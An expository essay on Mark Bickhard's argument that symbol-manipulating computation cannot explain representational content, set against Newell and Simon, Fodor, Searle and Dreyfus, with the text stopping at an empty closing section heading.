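# Mark Bickhard's "Troubles with Computationalism" and his critique of the computational theory of mind

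## The computational theory of mind and the case for it

Mark Bickhard, a philosopher and psychologist at Lehigh University, argues that computing with symbols cannot explain how a mind comes to represent anything. A symbol in a computer stands for something only because somebody already knows what it stands for, so Bickhard concludes that anyone who builds a mind out of such symbols has assumed what needed explaining.

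Bickhard criticizes the computational theory of mind, or computationalism, which holds that thinking is computation. In its classical form, thinking is the rule-governed manipulation of symbols that represent things. Michael Rescorla, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, warns against the phrase "the computer metaphor" because, on the classical view, the mind literally is a computing system, made of neurons instead of silicon chips. Colombo (2026), in *Computational Theory of Mind*, describes the theory as the main paradigm in cognitive science today and one of the most contentious approaches to the mind.

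The idea predates the computer. In the seventeenth century Thomas Hobbes speculated that thinking might break down into simple operations that a physical mechanism could perform. Piccinini's *Computationalism in the Philosophy of Mind* (2009) dates the modern theory to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts argued that the brain embodies a logical calculus. Their main evidence was that neurons send all-or-none signals, a little like digital switches. The model severely simplified real neurons, but it came with a workable research programme of designing machines that perform cognitive tasks. By the 1960s the theory was popular in artificial intelligence, psychology and philosophy.

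### Form and meaning

"Computation" has a fairly strict sense here. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine with an endless tape of cells, each of which can hold one symbol from a finite alphabet. A scanner reads one cell at a time, and the machine is always in one of a finite number of internal states. At each step it writes a symbol, erases one, or moves one cell to the left or right. A table lists the action and the next state for every combination of current symbol and internal state, without reference to what the symbols mean. Turing argued that a suitable machine of this kind could carry out any step-by-step procedure that a person can carry out with marks on paper.

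Suppose a toy program keeps a list of English sentences and has one rule: when it finds a sentence of the form "the X is on the Y", it adds the sentence "the Y is not empty". Given "the cup is on the table", it adds "the table is not empty". It does this by matching strings of letters, without using their meanings, so given "the blick is on the dorf" it would add "the dorf is not empty". It would run just as smoothly if the rule were changed to add "the Y is on fire". The first rule is good and the second is bad because a table with a cup on it is not empty but is rarely on fire, and explaining that difference requires saying what the words mean.

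Arithmetic, the example Block and Rey (1998) use in *Mind, computational theories of*, works the same way. The rules of addition apply to numerals, which are marks that name numbers. A child who has learned to write 2 and carry 1 on seeing a 7 above a 5 is following a rule about marks. The rule gives correct sums if the marks name numbers in base ten, but not if they name numbers in base eight.

A computational theory of mind must therefore explain both the rules by which symbols change and what gives the symbols their representational content. Representational content is what a mental state or symbol represents the world as being, and so what can make it true or false. A theory of pocket calculators can leave content out because users supply it when they read the display, but nobody inside a head reads the symbols there. Yet someone who believes that the cup is on the table has a belief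 about a cup, and can be wrong about it. Philosophers call this aboutness intentionality. In *Representational Content in Humans and Machines* (1993), Bickhard asks what makes a representation of a dog represent a dog rather than something else or nothing.

### Newell and Simon's symbol systems

The boldest statement of the classical theory came from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of Carnegie-Mellon University, who had built some of the first artificial intelligence programs. They gave it in October 1975, in a lecture on receiving the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), they define a physical symbol system as a machine that contains physical patterns, called symbols, and expressions made up of them, together with processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. They hypothesize that "a physical symbol system has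 the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action."

"Sufficient" means that any such system, if it is large enough, could be organised to show general intelligence. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, people included, will turn out on analysis to be such a system. Newell and Simon compared the claim to the germ theory of disease, from which doctors knew what kind of cause to look for long before anyone had identified most germs. They said that their claim could be false and that they knew of no way to prove it by logic alone.

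Newell and Simon also addressed meaning. In their account, early work on computing set meaning aside, and later work brought it back. Logicians first made progress by treating logic as a game with "meaningless tokens", and Turing's machine treated symbols the same way. Meaning returned in 1956 with list processing, a programming technique in which an item in memory can hold the address of another list. Colleagues kept asking Newell and Simon which list finally held the data, and found it strange that there were only symbols pointing to further symbols. Newell and Simon called this pointing designation. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it.

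Designation in this sense is a kind of access. A machine can follow a memory address to reach a list, but it is less clear how it has access to a cup. A robot with a camera may behave in ways that depend on a cup, and so meet the definition, but this does not settle whether the robot represents the cup or only reacts to it. The colleagues' question was better than the anecdote suggests, and Bickhard's critique of computationalism starts from a closely related one.

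Newell and Simon's evidence was mostly working programs. Their Logic Theorist had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic, and one of its proofs was simpler than theirs. Chess programs had gone from legal play to the level of human beginners, and within ten or fifteen years to competing with serious amateurs. These programs bore on sufficiency, and Newell and Simon turned to psychology for evidence of necessity. Experimenters asked people to think aloud while solving a problem, studied the transcripts, and wrote programs to reproduce the steps. Many of the mechanisms in the General Problem Solver, a program meant to separate general problem-solving methods from any one subject, came from such transcripts.

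Newell and Simon also offered an answer to an old puzzle from Plato's *Meno*, in which Meno asks Socrates how anyone can search for what they do not know, since they would not recognise it on finding it. They reply that to have a problem is to have a test for solutions and a way of generating candidates. A chess player can recognise checkmate at once and still have no procedure that produces a winning move on the first try, so the player has to search. They think intelligence lies largely in making that search short. This answer came out of writing programs, and it is good philosophy whether or not the wider theory is right.

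The case for sufficiency has held up better than the case for necessity. The case for necessity rested partly on the lack of a serious rival, since neither behaviourism nor Gestalt psychology had shown that its mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour on complex tasks. Connectionism, the modelling of cognition with networks of simple connected units, became such a rival when it was revived in the 1980s. Of the later milestones that Rescorla lists in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, fits the picture of symbols and search, while the image classifier AlexNet (2012) and the language model GPT-3 (2020) are neural networks. As Piccinini points out, many connectionists hold that their networks compute, and so count as computationalists themselves. On that view, the networks' successes support the broad computational theory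 but give much less support to the claim that intelligence requires classical symbols.

### Fodor on how thoughts can be causes

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave a different argument for the theory. Suppose someone believes that it is raining, and that if it is raining the road is slippery. These two beliefs cause a third, that the road is slippery, and are also good reasons for it. It is not obvious how one process could account for both, since beliefs are good reasons because of what they mean, but only physical events can cause changes in the brain.

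In *Psychosemantics* (1987) Fodor answered that computers show how to "connect semantical with causal properties for symbols". A symbol has a physical shape, and a shape can have effects. Logicians had shown that many good inferences depend only on the form of the sentences involved. For example, "Q" follows from "P" and "if P then Q" whatever P and Q are about, and the inference never leads from truths to a falsehood. If a machine's causal workings follow such rules, its steps will respect the meanings of its symbols even though it responds only to their shapes. If thoughts are sentences in the brain, and the brain is a machine of this kind, then one thought can cause another and the sequence can still make sense.

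Fodor called the system of inner sentences the language of thought, or Mentalese. Two further facts support it. People can think an unlimited number of different thoughts, if one sets aside limits of memory and lifespan. Philosophers call this productivity. The thoughts a person can have are also related, so that anyone able to think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This is known as systematicity. An earlier computational theory, which Hilary Putnam proposed in the 1960s, identified each mental state with a single state of a machine. Ned Block and Fodor objected in 1972 that such a machine has only finitely many states, and that the states have no internal parts that could relate one thought to another. In Mentalese, the words JOHN, LOVES and MARY can combine in different ways, and the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts and how they fit together.

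This is probably the best argument for the classical theory, since it describes a mechanism for something that had looked close to magic. But every step in it starts from symbols that already have content. The rule for "if P then Q" preserves truth only if P and Q are the kind of thing that can be true. Similarly, the meaning of JOHN LOVES MARY follows from the meanings of its three words, so those words must already have meanings. Fodor openly acknowledged this dependence in his 1975 slogan, quoted by Colombo, "no computation without representation", although some computationalists have since dropped that requirement.

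### Simon and Bickhard in the same volume

The psychologist William O'Donohue and the philosopher Richard Kitchener put the two sides next to each other in their collection *The Philosophy of Psychology* (1996), published by Sage. Its part on cognitive science opens with Simon's *Computational Theories of Cognition* (1996), on pages 160 to 173, and Bickhard's chapter comes directly after it.

Simon's chapter in *The Philosophy of Psychology* took up the familiar complaint that computers lack intuition, insight and creativity. According to Raabe's (2000) review of the book, the chapter describes how research on human cognition had brought technology closer to overcoming these supposed limits. The 1975 lecture used the same method of picking a capacity that people think is beyond machines, finding out how humans exercise it, and trying to make a program do the same.

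Even if Simon is entirely right about this, Bickhard's question remains. Suppose a program finds a proof that any mathematician would call creative. We can still ask what makes the symbols in the proof be about numbers for the program, as they are for the mathematician who reads it. Simon resisted the question by saying that aboutness is nothing more than designation, so a system that has the right access to things and acts well on it has no further content to acquire. But the program's performance alone does not show that aboutness is only designation.

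The title of Bickhard's *Troubles with Computationalism* (1996, pp. 173–183) recalls Block's well-known paper "Troubles with Functionalism", which Bickhard had cited in 1993. According to his *Vita* (2016), Bickhard earned a degree in mathematics, a master's in statistics and a doctorate in human development, all from the University of Chicago, and has held a chair in cognitive robotics and the philosophy of knowledge at Lehigh since 1990.

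The chapter is short and comes in the middle of a long series of works. The 1993 article sets out the criticism in detail, along with Bickhard's own theory of representation. In *Foundational Issues in Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science* (1995), Bickhard and the computer scientist Loren Terveen apply the criticism to the main research projects of the day. These include SOAR, a general architecture for problem solving that Newell helped to create, and CYC, an attempt to write down common-sense knowledge for a computer. They also examine connectionist networks. Later papers put more weight on the positive theory. In *The Interactivist Model* (2009), Bickhard bases it on a metaphysics in which the world consists of processes, not substances.

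### The missing theory of encoding

Bickhard calls the symbols that computationalists rely on "encodings." An encoding represents something by standing in for it, as three dots stand in for the letter S in Morse code. The dots represent S because people who already knew the letter agreed that they would. There was no such agreement for the first symbols in a mind, and a naturalistic theory would have to explain their content in terms that the natural sciences could accept, without using notions like meaning or reference.

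In "A Situated Grandmother?", a 1987 article on Jon Barwise and John Perry's rival approach to meaning, Fodor conceded that nobody had such a theory. He distinguished containing information from encoding it. The rings of a tree vary with its age, so they contain information about its age, but nobody thinks that the tree represents how old it is. Bickhard quotes Fodor as saying that "we haven't got a ghost of a Naturalistic theory" about what makes the difference. Downes (2007) quotes a longer extract in *Naming Does Not Necessitate Existence*, a critical response to another of Bickhard's papers. In that extract, Fodor says that a theory of encoding is what is needed to connect semantics to "the computational story about thinking", and describes it as "pie in the sky so far". Downes, who writes about education, thought that relying on Fodor brought a good deal of unwanted baggage. Bickhard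 replied that the quotation mattered because a leading defender of encodings had admitted that no one knew how there could be any.

In *Psychosemantics*, published the same year as this admission, Fodor made a first attempt at part of the missing theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*. He proposed, roughly, that a symbol means dog if dogs cause it to occur, and if anything else that causes it does so only because dogs do. Three years later he wrote that there was still "no adequate account" of how mental representations get their meaning, and he kept looking for one. Bickhard thinks the search is hopeless as long as basic representations are assumed to be encodings, because a basic encoding would need content before anything could give it content.

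## Why Bickhard holds that encodings cannot supply content

Morse code is useful because dots and dashes, unlike printed letters, can travel down a telegraph wire. Computer codes are useful because a machine can rearrange bit patterns far faster than anyone could rearrange letters on paper. In both cases the code changes the form of a representation but keeps its content, which people using the code must already understand.

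Bickhard accepts codes of this sort but rejects what he calls encodingism, the assumption that all representation ultimately consists of encodings. In the 1993 article, he gave the following incoherence argument against it.

1. An encoding gets its content from another representation, which it stands in for. Three dots get theirs from "S".
2. The other representation may be an encoding too, and borrow its content in turn. X can stand in for Y, and Y for Z. But the borrowing has to stop somewhere, or nothing in the chain would have any content to lend.
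3. So there is a bottom level of representations that borrow from no others.
4. If encodingism is true, the representations at the bottom are also encodings. Call one of them X.
5. X cannot get its content from another representation, because then it would not be at the bottom.
6. That leaves X itself as the source. But all X can provide is "'X' represents whatever it is that 'X' represents", which is like a dictionary that defines "blick" as "a blick".
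7. So X has no content, and without content it is not an encoding. Encodingism requires X to be an encoding and also makes that impossible.

Bickhard (1998), in *Whither Representation?*, grants that people can learn new things through a code, as they do by telegraph. A family can learn from a telegram that a ship has sunk, but the telegram conveys this by arranging letters and words the family already understands. Bickhard's argument concerns where the first contents came from, when there were no existing contents to arrange.

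The argument has a gap between steps 5 and 6. X might get its content from some ordinary physical fact, such as the fact that dogs cause X to occur, rather than from another representation or from itself. Fodor looked for the missing theory of content in facts of this kind. In much of the 1993 article, Bickhard tries to close the gap by going through the possible sources of content.

### Where else content might come from

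One objection is that Morse code is a bad model, because three dots stand for another symbol, while the symbol CUP in a mind or a program is supposed to stand for cups. Bickhard replies that a programmer who stipulates that CUP represents cups must already be able to think about cups. Whether the stipulation reads "CUP represents cups" or "CUP stands in for the word 'cup'", the content comes from the programmer, who understands the word. The program has no access to the stipulation and no sign that there is one, so the link from the symbol to the thing is also borrowed.

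Bickhard makes the same point about maps in *How to Build a Machine with Emergent Representational Content* (1991). A small cross on a map might represent a church, but only to a reader who knows the cross marks something and can think about churches.

When a fly passes, the activity in a frog's retina varies with the pattern of light, and the frog flicks out its tongue. Biologists would often say that the activity encodes the light. They have found a factual correspondence, which is a causal or statistical link between an internal state and something outside. Nobody stipulated this link, and it holds whether or not the system knows of it. Bickhard accepts that the link exists and that it helps to explain how frogs get fed. But the biologist knows what corresponds to what because he can examine both the light and the neurons, while the frog has only the neural activity. To treat that activity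 as standing for a pattern of light, the frog would need some other way of representing light, and then it would already have the content that the correspondence was supposed to provide.

Correspondences are also far too common to supply content. Smoke corresponds to fire, and the neutrinos that reach the Earth correspond to fusion in the sun, yet smoke represents fire only to someone who already has the idea of fire. The activity in a frog's retina corresponds to the light, but also to the surface of the fly, to the electrons in that surface and to quantum events in the retinal cells. To decide which of these it represents, some philosophers choose the correspondence that makes the frog's behaviour useful, or the one that natural selection favoured. Bickhard thinks that an observer may well learn from this which correspondence matters to the frog's survival, but that it gives the frog no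 knowledge of any of them. He thinks the same of connectionist networks. Training can produce a reliable link between a pattern of activity and a category of inputs, but it does not give the network knowledge of the link or the category.

Psychologists who study the senses often appeal to transduction, the conversion of one form of energy into another, to explain how sensory states get their content. The retina does turn light into electrical activity. In 1981 Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used this idea against James Gibson, a psychologist who held that perception does not depend on inference. They argued that because vision must pick up information from light, the visual system must transduce "that the light is so-and-so". Bickhard accepts the premise but calls the inference a non sequitur. Energy conversion is enough to produce a state that varies with the light, and such a state is useful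 to an animal. But nothing in the physics of the retina explains how a state gets the content that the light is a certain way.

Bickhard supports this point with Fodor's own example of paramecia, single-celled organisms that respond selectively to their surroundings. Fodor argued that paramecia have no mental representations because they only convert stimuli, a process called transduction, and make no inferences. In people, however, transduction is supposed to produce the representations from which inference starts. It would therefore have to produce content in people but not in paramecia, although it is equally lawful in both and involves no inference in either. If transduction does produce content, paramecia have it too; otherwise, human inference has nothing to work on.

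This is a fair objection to Fodor, but it does not apply to everyone who explains content by correspondence, because some would accept that a paramecium has very simple representations.

Fodor argued that basic concepts cannot be learned or developed, and concluded that they must all be innate. But if nothing can produce content where there was none before, natural selection cannot do it either. Bickhard asks, "If content has to come from somewhere, from where did evolution get it?" He thinks Fodor noticed a real difficulty but blamed it on learning instead of on the theory of representation.

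Bickhard also argues more generally that representation must have arisen from things that represented nothing, since there was none at the Big Bang and there is some now. An encoding always gets its content from an earlier representation, so the first representations were not encodings. A theory that explains all representation as combinations of basic encodings therefore cannot also explain where those encodings came from. In the 1993 article, Bickhard compares basic encodings to phlogiston and caloric, the substances that chemists and physicists once used to explain fire and heat.

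This argument works well against Fodor's innate concepts and against anyone who takes the basic symbols as given. It is weaker against a causal theory of content, because a causal theorist can agree that content had a beginning and say that it began when the right causal links formed. Bickhard can reject that answer only by relying on his earlier argument against correspondence.

Bickhard wants a theory of content that covers observers as well as the systems they describe, so it cannot treat all content as something observers attribute. That treatment may be enough for a pocket calculator. Applied to the frog, it implies that the frog's neurons represent flies only in the sense that it is useful for biologists to describe them that way. But the biologists have thoughts about flies too, and if those thoughts have content only because somebody else attributes it to them, we still have to explain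 the content of that person's thoughts.

### Content for the system itself

These answers depend on a premise missing from the numbered steps, that content must be available to the system itself. The 1993 article includes this premise in its definition of representational content as the system's knowledge of what a representation is supposed to represent. On that definition, a bare correspondence cannot be content, because the frog knows nothing about it.

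A defender of correspondence can reject the definition. People digest food without knowing any chemistry, and perhaps a frog's neural state can be about flies without the frog knowing what makes it so. If that is right, content can come from a physical fact, and the argument fails at step 6. So the charge of logical incoherence is too strong. Encodingism contradicts itself if an encoding is by definition a stand-in for another representation, as in Morse code, but a causal theorist who uses the word "encoding" need not mean that.

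Still, there is a good reason to want something like Bickhard's premise. When the toy program adds a false sentence about the table to its list, nothing goes wrong for the program. But if someone believes that the cup is on the table, reaches for it, and finds it isn't there, something has gone wrong for them, whether or not anyone else is there to notice.

The word "knowledge" also causes trouble for Bickhard. If knowing what a representation represents required a second representation, the regress would start again and defeat every account of representation, including interactivism. Bickhard is more careful in the 1991 paper, where an element has content insofar as the system can use it as a representation. Content therefore belongs to the way the system works, not to the element alone. This is surprisingly close to Newell and Simon's idea of designation, which also rests on what the system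 can do. Bickhard adds that the use must amount to taking the surroundings to be a certain way, and that it must be possible for this to be wrong from the system's own point of view. I think this is the better version of the premise, but it requires less than the 1993 definition, so a computationalist has a better chance of meeting it.

### Representing by anticipating

Bickhard's alternative, interactivism, holds that a system represents by anticipating which interactions are possible, and that these anticipations can be wrong. The 1993 article explains this with a simple example. Bickhard uses only automata theory, the mathematics of machines like Turing's, and leaves timing aside. One part of a system interacts with its surroundings and finishes in one of two internal states, A or B. The system also has a goal and two strategies for reaching it, S120 and S137. When the goal is active,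 state A leads to S120 and state B to S137.

Bickhard does not say what the strategies are, but we can use the frog as an example. Let A be the state that the frog's visual system reaches when something small and dark moves nearby. Let S120 be a tongue flick that normally ends with the frog swallowing, and let S137 be a hop to another spot.

State A has no content on its own. It separates situations that produce A from those that produce B, but the frog has no information about what the situations in either group have in common. A light sensor or a trained network does the same kind of sorting. Bickhard thinks other theorists go wrong here by attaching the label "fly" to A.

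The connection between A and S120 supplies the content. Because A makes the frog ready to flick its tongue, the frog in effect takes its situation to be one where flicking will work. In Bickhard's words, "A-type environments are S120-type environments". This claim is implicit in how the system's parts are connected, not stated in a sentence in the frog's head, but it is about the surroundings and can be false. If the small dark thing is a drifting seed and the tongue misses it, the frog does not swallow, and S120 does not reach the internal state where it should have ended. A strategy can also finish properly without meeting the goal, as when the frog swallows the seed and is just as hungry as before.

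The frog can detect these failures because the outcome it anticipates is a state of the frog. It only has to register whether it reached that state. It does not have to compare an inner picture of a fly with a real fly, which would take a second way of representing flies. In the 1998 paper, Bickhard says the system might then repeat the interaction, try another one, start solving the problem, or learn.

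For Bickhard, a goal in the minimal sense is a switch that keeps sending the system back to its strategies until some internal condition holds. His example is a thermostat, in which a metal strip bends with the temperature and switches the furnace on or off without representing any temperature. Goals of this kind therefore don't presuppose representation, although we usually think of a goal as an idea of what one wants.

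The word "failure" raises a harder problem. A stone that rolls downhill and stops halfway has not failed at anything, and if the frog fails only because a biologist describes it that way, the account again depends on an observer. Bickhard responds by tying function to survival. A flame helps to maintain the high temperature it needs to burn, whether or not anyone is watching. A more complex system can switch between several ways of keeping itself going as conditions change. For Bickhard, part of such a system has a function if its effects make the system, or others like it, more likely to exist in the future. A frog whose tongue-flicks keep failing will starve even if no one interprets them as failures.

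On this account, the frog represents very little, roughly "flicking will work here". Bickhard accepts this, and thinks that even single-celled organisms might have representation of this minimal kind. He counts this in the theory's favour, since a capacity with no simple version would have been unlikely to evolve. Such minimal content also solves the problem of too many correspondences. The activity in the frog's retina also corresponds to the electrons in the fly, but this doesn't matter because the frog represents whether the flick will work.

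Representing an ordinary object takes a great many linked anticipations. Bickhard uses the example of a child's toy block. The child can look at it from several sides, turn it over, drop it, throw it or chew it. Any one of these interactions indicates that the others are available, perhaps with a step in between. The whole pattern still holds after the child puts the block in the toy box and walks away, but not if the block is burned or crushed. For Bickhard, to represent the block is to have this stable web of anticipations, an idea he adapts from Jean Piaget's studies of how infants come to know objects. Since a child can't physically handle numbers, Bickhard proposes a second system that interacts with the first and represents properties of how it works. The account of the block is quite convincing, but the account of numbers is only a sketch in these papers, and much of mathematics would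 have to rest on it.

Bickhard's account still allows for encodings. Once a child has the web of anticipations about the block, an inner symbol BLOCK can stand in for that web, just as three dots stand in for S in Morse code. The symbol borrows its content from the web, and may be much easier to store and combine with other symbols than the web is. The web does not get its content the same way, because it does not stand in for anything else. Bickhard even allows that symbols backed in this way could support the rule-governed inference that Fodor describes, so a mind that did not start with classical computation might still come to contain a good deal of it.

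## How Bickhard's objection differs from Searle's and Dreyfus's

Others had objected before Bickhard that computers handle symbols without knowing what they mean. John Searle and Hubert Dreyfus, colleagues in philosophy at Berkeley, made famous attacks on artificial intelligence, Dreyfus from 1965 and Searle from 1980. *Dreyfus Searle Debate* (2019) treats both as fierce critics of the idea that machines could match human intelligence. Bickhard is more hopeful about machines. The 1993 article offers interactivism partly as a framework "for building machines with genuine representation."

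### Searle's Chinese room

Searle was responding to some researchers' claim that programs like those of Roger Schank's group at Yale literally understood stories. The programs answered questions about short stories using "scripts", stored outlines of familiar events such as a meal in a restaurant. If a customer in a story got a burnt hamburger and stormed out without paying, a program could answer that the customer had not eaten it, although the story didn't include this detail.

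Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined being locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in strings of symbols that, unknown to him, are questions. He looks up the shapes in the rule book and passes back other strings, which are good answers. To the people outside, the room seems to contain a Chinese speaker, but Searle doesn't understand a word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle concluded that no computer could understand Chinese just by running the program, since a computer has nothing that the person in the room lacks.

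Searle argued that a program consists of formal rules for handling symbols, whereas thoughts have content, and formal rules are not enough to produce content. He accepted the use of computers to simulate thinking, which he called "weak AI", but rejected "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer really understands. The argument drew so many replies that the computer scientist Pat Hayes defined cognitive science as the ongoing project of refuting it.

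A common reply is that Searle is only part of the system, and that the whole room might understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head, and still not understand. This doesn't quite settle the matter, because a person may lack an ability that some larger or smaller system has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Cole's thought experiment in which each of his neurons is conscious. Even if the neurons thought only in Chinese, together they might still produce someone who understands only English.

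The robot reply is to put the computer inside a robot, with a camera for input and motors for output. The computer's symbol for a hamburger would then have some connection with hamburgers. Searle pointed out that anyone who makes this reply has already conceded that handling symbols is not enough. He then imagined the room inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera, and some of those he passes out move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know this and just has more symbols to look up.

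In Searle's view, which he called biological naturalism, brains cause minds through their particular biology, much as stomachs cause digestion. He thought a computer model of thinking doesn't think, just as a computer model of digestion doesn't digest anything. The same program can run on machines made of very different materials, so a description of the program leaves out whatever powers the brain has. Searle allowed that another machine might think if it had causal powers equal to the brain's, but he said little about which powers these were.

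Searle extended the argument to neural networks in *Scientific American* in 1990. He imagined a gym full of people who speak only English, each doing the work of one unit in a network. Together they could produce the right Chinese output without any of them understanding Chinese.

### Rules and causes

Bickhard and Terveen (1995), in *Foundational Issues in Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science*, agree with Searle that following rules for empty symbols does not give the symbols content. But they think the person in Searle's Chinese room is a misleading model of a computer. In the room, Searle reads the English rule book, understands it, and follows its instructions. A computer does not read its program this way. Loading the program changes the machine's physical state, and so changes what each input will cause it to do.

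Searle could accept all this, since his conclusion does not depend on computers reading anything. The point still matters because it shifts attention from the rules to the causal organisation that a program produces in a machine. Searle and Bickhard both think that a purely formal description misses something about that organisation. Searle looks for it in the brain's biology, while Bickhard looks at how a system guides its interactions with its surroundings and registers whether they went as anticipated.

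Suppose the rule book in the Chinese room contains a misprint, and Searle passes out a wrong answer about the hamburger. The people outside may notice the error, but nothing in the room distinguishes the wrong answer from a right one. In *The Interactivist Model*, Bickhard argues that a theory of representation must explain how a system can detect at least some of its own errors, because a system that could not detect them could not learn from them or correct its behaviour.

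Bickhard connects this with an old sceptical argument. To check whether our representations are accurate, we would have to compare them with the world, but we only know the world through our representations. Most philosophers who reject the conclusion look for a flaw in the argument, but Bickhard thinks it is valid for encodings and concludes that our basic representations cannot be encodings. The argument does not apply to anticipations, which the frog can check against its own internal states.

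### Why timing matters

Bickhard and Terveen also object that nothing in the Chinese room depends on timing. Searle could take ten years to look up an answer, and it would still be correct.

A Turing machine's table likewise fixes what the machine does next, but not when. An addition is the same computation whether each step takes a nanosecond or a week, and whether the steps are evenly or unevenly spaced. The timing hardly matters for addition.

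Timing matters when a system interacts with something that is changing. To keep a child's swing going, an adult has to push at the right point in each cycle. The same pushes in the same order will stop the swing if they come half a cycle late. A list of steps doesn't distinguish these two cases. If representing the world consists in anticipating how interactions will turn out, as Bickhard thinks, then a description that leaves out timing also leaves out part of what gives a representation its content.

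*We should only expect to find the Computational Mind beyond the scope* compares Turing-style computation to the batch jobs of early computers, which took all their input at the start and then returned their output. The paper argues that some behaviours that matter for explaining minds "cannot even be specified" within this framework. It still looks for a computational mind, but outside the limits of Turing's model.

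The timing argument counts against the claim that running the right program is enough, whatever runs it and however fast. Two machines could go through the same steps at different speeds, and only one of them would keep the swing going. On Bickhard's account, they might then differ in what they represent. The argument doesn't refute the weaker claim that a programmed machine can interact with a changing world. Real computers have clocks, and engineers routinely write programs that must respond within milliseconds, such as those that modern car brakes depend on.

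Bickhard had been making this point since 1983, when he and D. Michael Richie argued that automata theory could not capture timing. He therefore turned to dynamic systems theory, the mathematics of how things change over time. A model that includes timing can still include computation, because a process that can speed up or slow down another can also, at the extreme, switch it on or off, and switches are enough to build a computer.

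In *Untimed and Misrepresented* (1992), Inman Harvey of the University of Sussex made a related complaint about connectionism. He argued that connectionists were still influenced by the computer metaphor and, because timing has a minor role in computation, had neglected networks in which signals take varying amounts of time to pass between units. He also thought that talk of representation in networks was confused, and that researchers should always make clear who or what uses a representation, and to whom it represents something. This second point is very close to Bickhard's question of whether a network's states represent anything for the network itself.

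Timing also matters to Searle's answer to the robot reply. Suppose the robot is crossing a road when a car appears. Searle, inside the robot, receives Chinese symbols and starts looking through the rule book. By the time he finds the symbols that would make the robot jump, the car has hit it. Searle can stipulate that he works extremely fast. He would still not understand Chinese, so timing alone doesn't refute him. But the whole robot would then be interacting successfully with its surroundings, and it is less obvious that we can infer what the robot represents from Searle's ignorance.

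### The robot reply without the room

In 2005 the philosopher Itay Shani used Bickhard's work to make another argument against the robot reply. Shani took the reply to reflect the dominant approach to content in philosophy, which connects symbols to the world by suitable links. Such a link might run from hamburgers through the robot's camera to a symbol. Shani argued that the system cannot appreciate this link from its own point of view, no matter how it handles the symbol, so the link cannot give the symbol content of its own.

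This argument doesn't depend on imagining what it is like to work inside a robot, so it avoids the dispute over whether Searle or the whole system must understand. But it shares Bickhard's premise that content must be available to the system itself, so it won't convince a causal theorist.

Bickhard makes a similar criticism of the psychologist Stevan Harnad, whose account of the problem of empty symbols is close to his own. Harnad seems to assume that the problem affects only symbolic representations, so symbols could still be grounded in nonsymbolic sensory representations. Bickhard's objection to transduction applies to those representations too.

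Even so, Bickhard would want to keep part of the robot reply. A robot can act on its surroundings in a way that a program that only answers questions in a sealed room cannot. In his view, the mistake is to use the camera and motors only to attach symbols to objects. The robot would have to use the results of its actions to check whether the world was as it had taken it to be.

### How far from biology?

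The conditions for content in Bickhard's 1991 paper require no biology, and a robot could in principle meet them.

The later theory seems more demanding, because Bickhard came to base the idea of going wrong on self-maintenance. In *The Interactivist Model*, Bickhard contrasts two ways of being stable. An atom stays as it is, even in isolation, unless something supplies enough energy to disrupt it. A flame or a living thing has to keep exchanging energy and materials with its surroundings, or it ceases to exist. One of Bickhard's examples is a bacterium that helps keep itself alive by swimming on when it is heading towards more sugar and tumbling when it is heading towards less.

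An ordinary computer is more like the atom. It can be left switched off for a year and still work afterwards, and its calculations normally do nothing to keep it in existence. If only self-maintaining systems can go wrong in the required sense, a machine with content of its own might have to be one that would cease to exist if it failed to maintain itself. This brings Bickhard closer to Searle than the 1991 paper suggests. However, Bickhard specifies the property that matters, self-maintenance, and his account doesn't restrict it to neurons or even to living cells.

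### Dreyfus on context and skill

Dreyfus's objection starts with common sense. In the report "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" (1965) and the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that formal rules could not capture important features of human thought. According to Susser's *Artificial Intelligence and the Body* (2013), Dreyfus rejected the assumptions that intelligence consists in processing context-free symbols by formal rules and that everything we can know can be expressed in separate, independent representations.

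These assumptions are much older than computers. In a 1988 essay, Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart trace them through Leibniz, who hoped to find "a kind of alphabet of human thoughts", to the young Ludwig Wittgenstein, who thought the world consisted of logically independent atomic facts. On this view, complex concepts must eventually break down into simple elements that represent simple features of the world.

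Susser illustrates the difficulty with an example from Wittgenstein's later work. A walker on a country road comes to a signpost with an arrow. The walker has to know that the arrow matters and the sturdiness of the post does not. That depends on recognising the post as a sign rather than somewhere to lock a bicycle. Recognising it as a sign depends on being in the middle of a journey, and knowing what counts as a journey requires a still larger context. If a program needs a rule to choose the right context, it will need another rule to apply that one, and so on without end. Researchers use the term "frame problem" for the general difficulty of working out what is relevant, although it has narrower uses too.

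In the 1960s and early 1970s, researchers often avoided the problem by writing programs for "micro-worlds", such as a table with a few coloured blocks, where they could decide beforehand which facts might matter. Dreyfus doubted that these methods would extend to everyday life. Fodor eventually conceded a good deal on this point. Susser quotes him as saying that if someone like Dreyfus asked why a digital computer should be a plausible mechanism for such wide-ranging thought, "the answering silence would be deafening".

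Dreyfus thought that people rarely face the problem because they are already involved in situations, with bodies, skills and concerns. Classical AI treated know-how as built from factual knowledge. Dreyfus argued the reverse, that we can reason about facts only because we already know how to get around in the world.

The body narrows down what is relevant. The structure of the brain and senses limits what we can perceive, and the shape of the body affects what we notice, since we meet things within reach early and often. Skilled people also tend to adjust themselves until they have the best hold on a situation, which Dreyfus, following the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, called maximal grip. For example, a gallery visitor will step back from a large painting until it looks right, usually without forming a belief about the correct distance.

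### Where Bickhard and Dreyfus part

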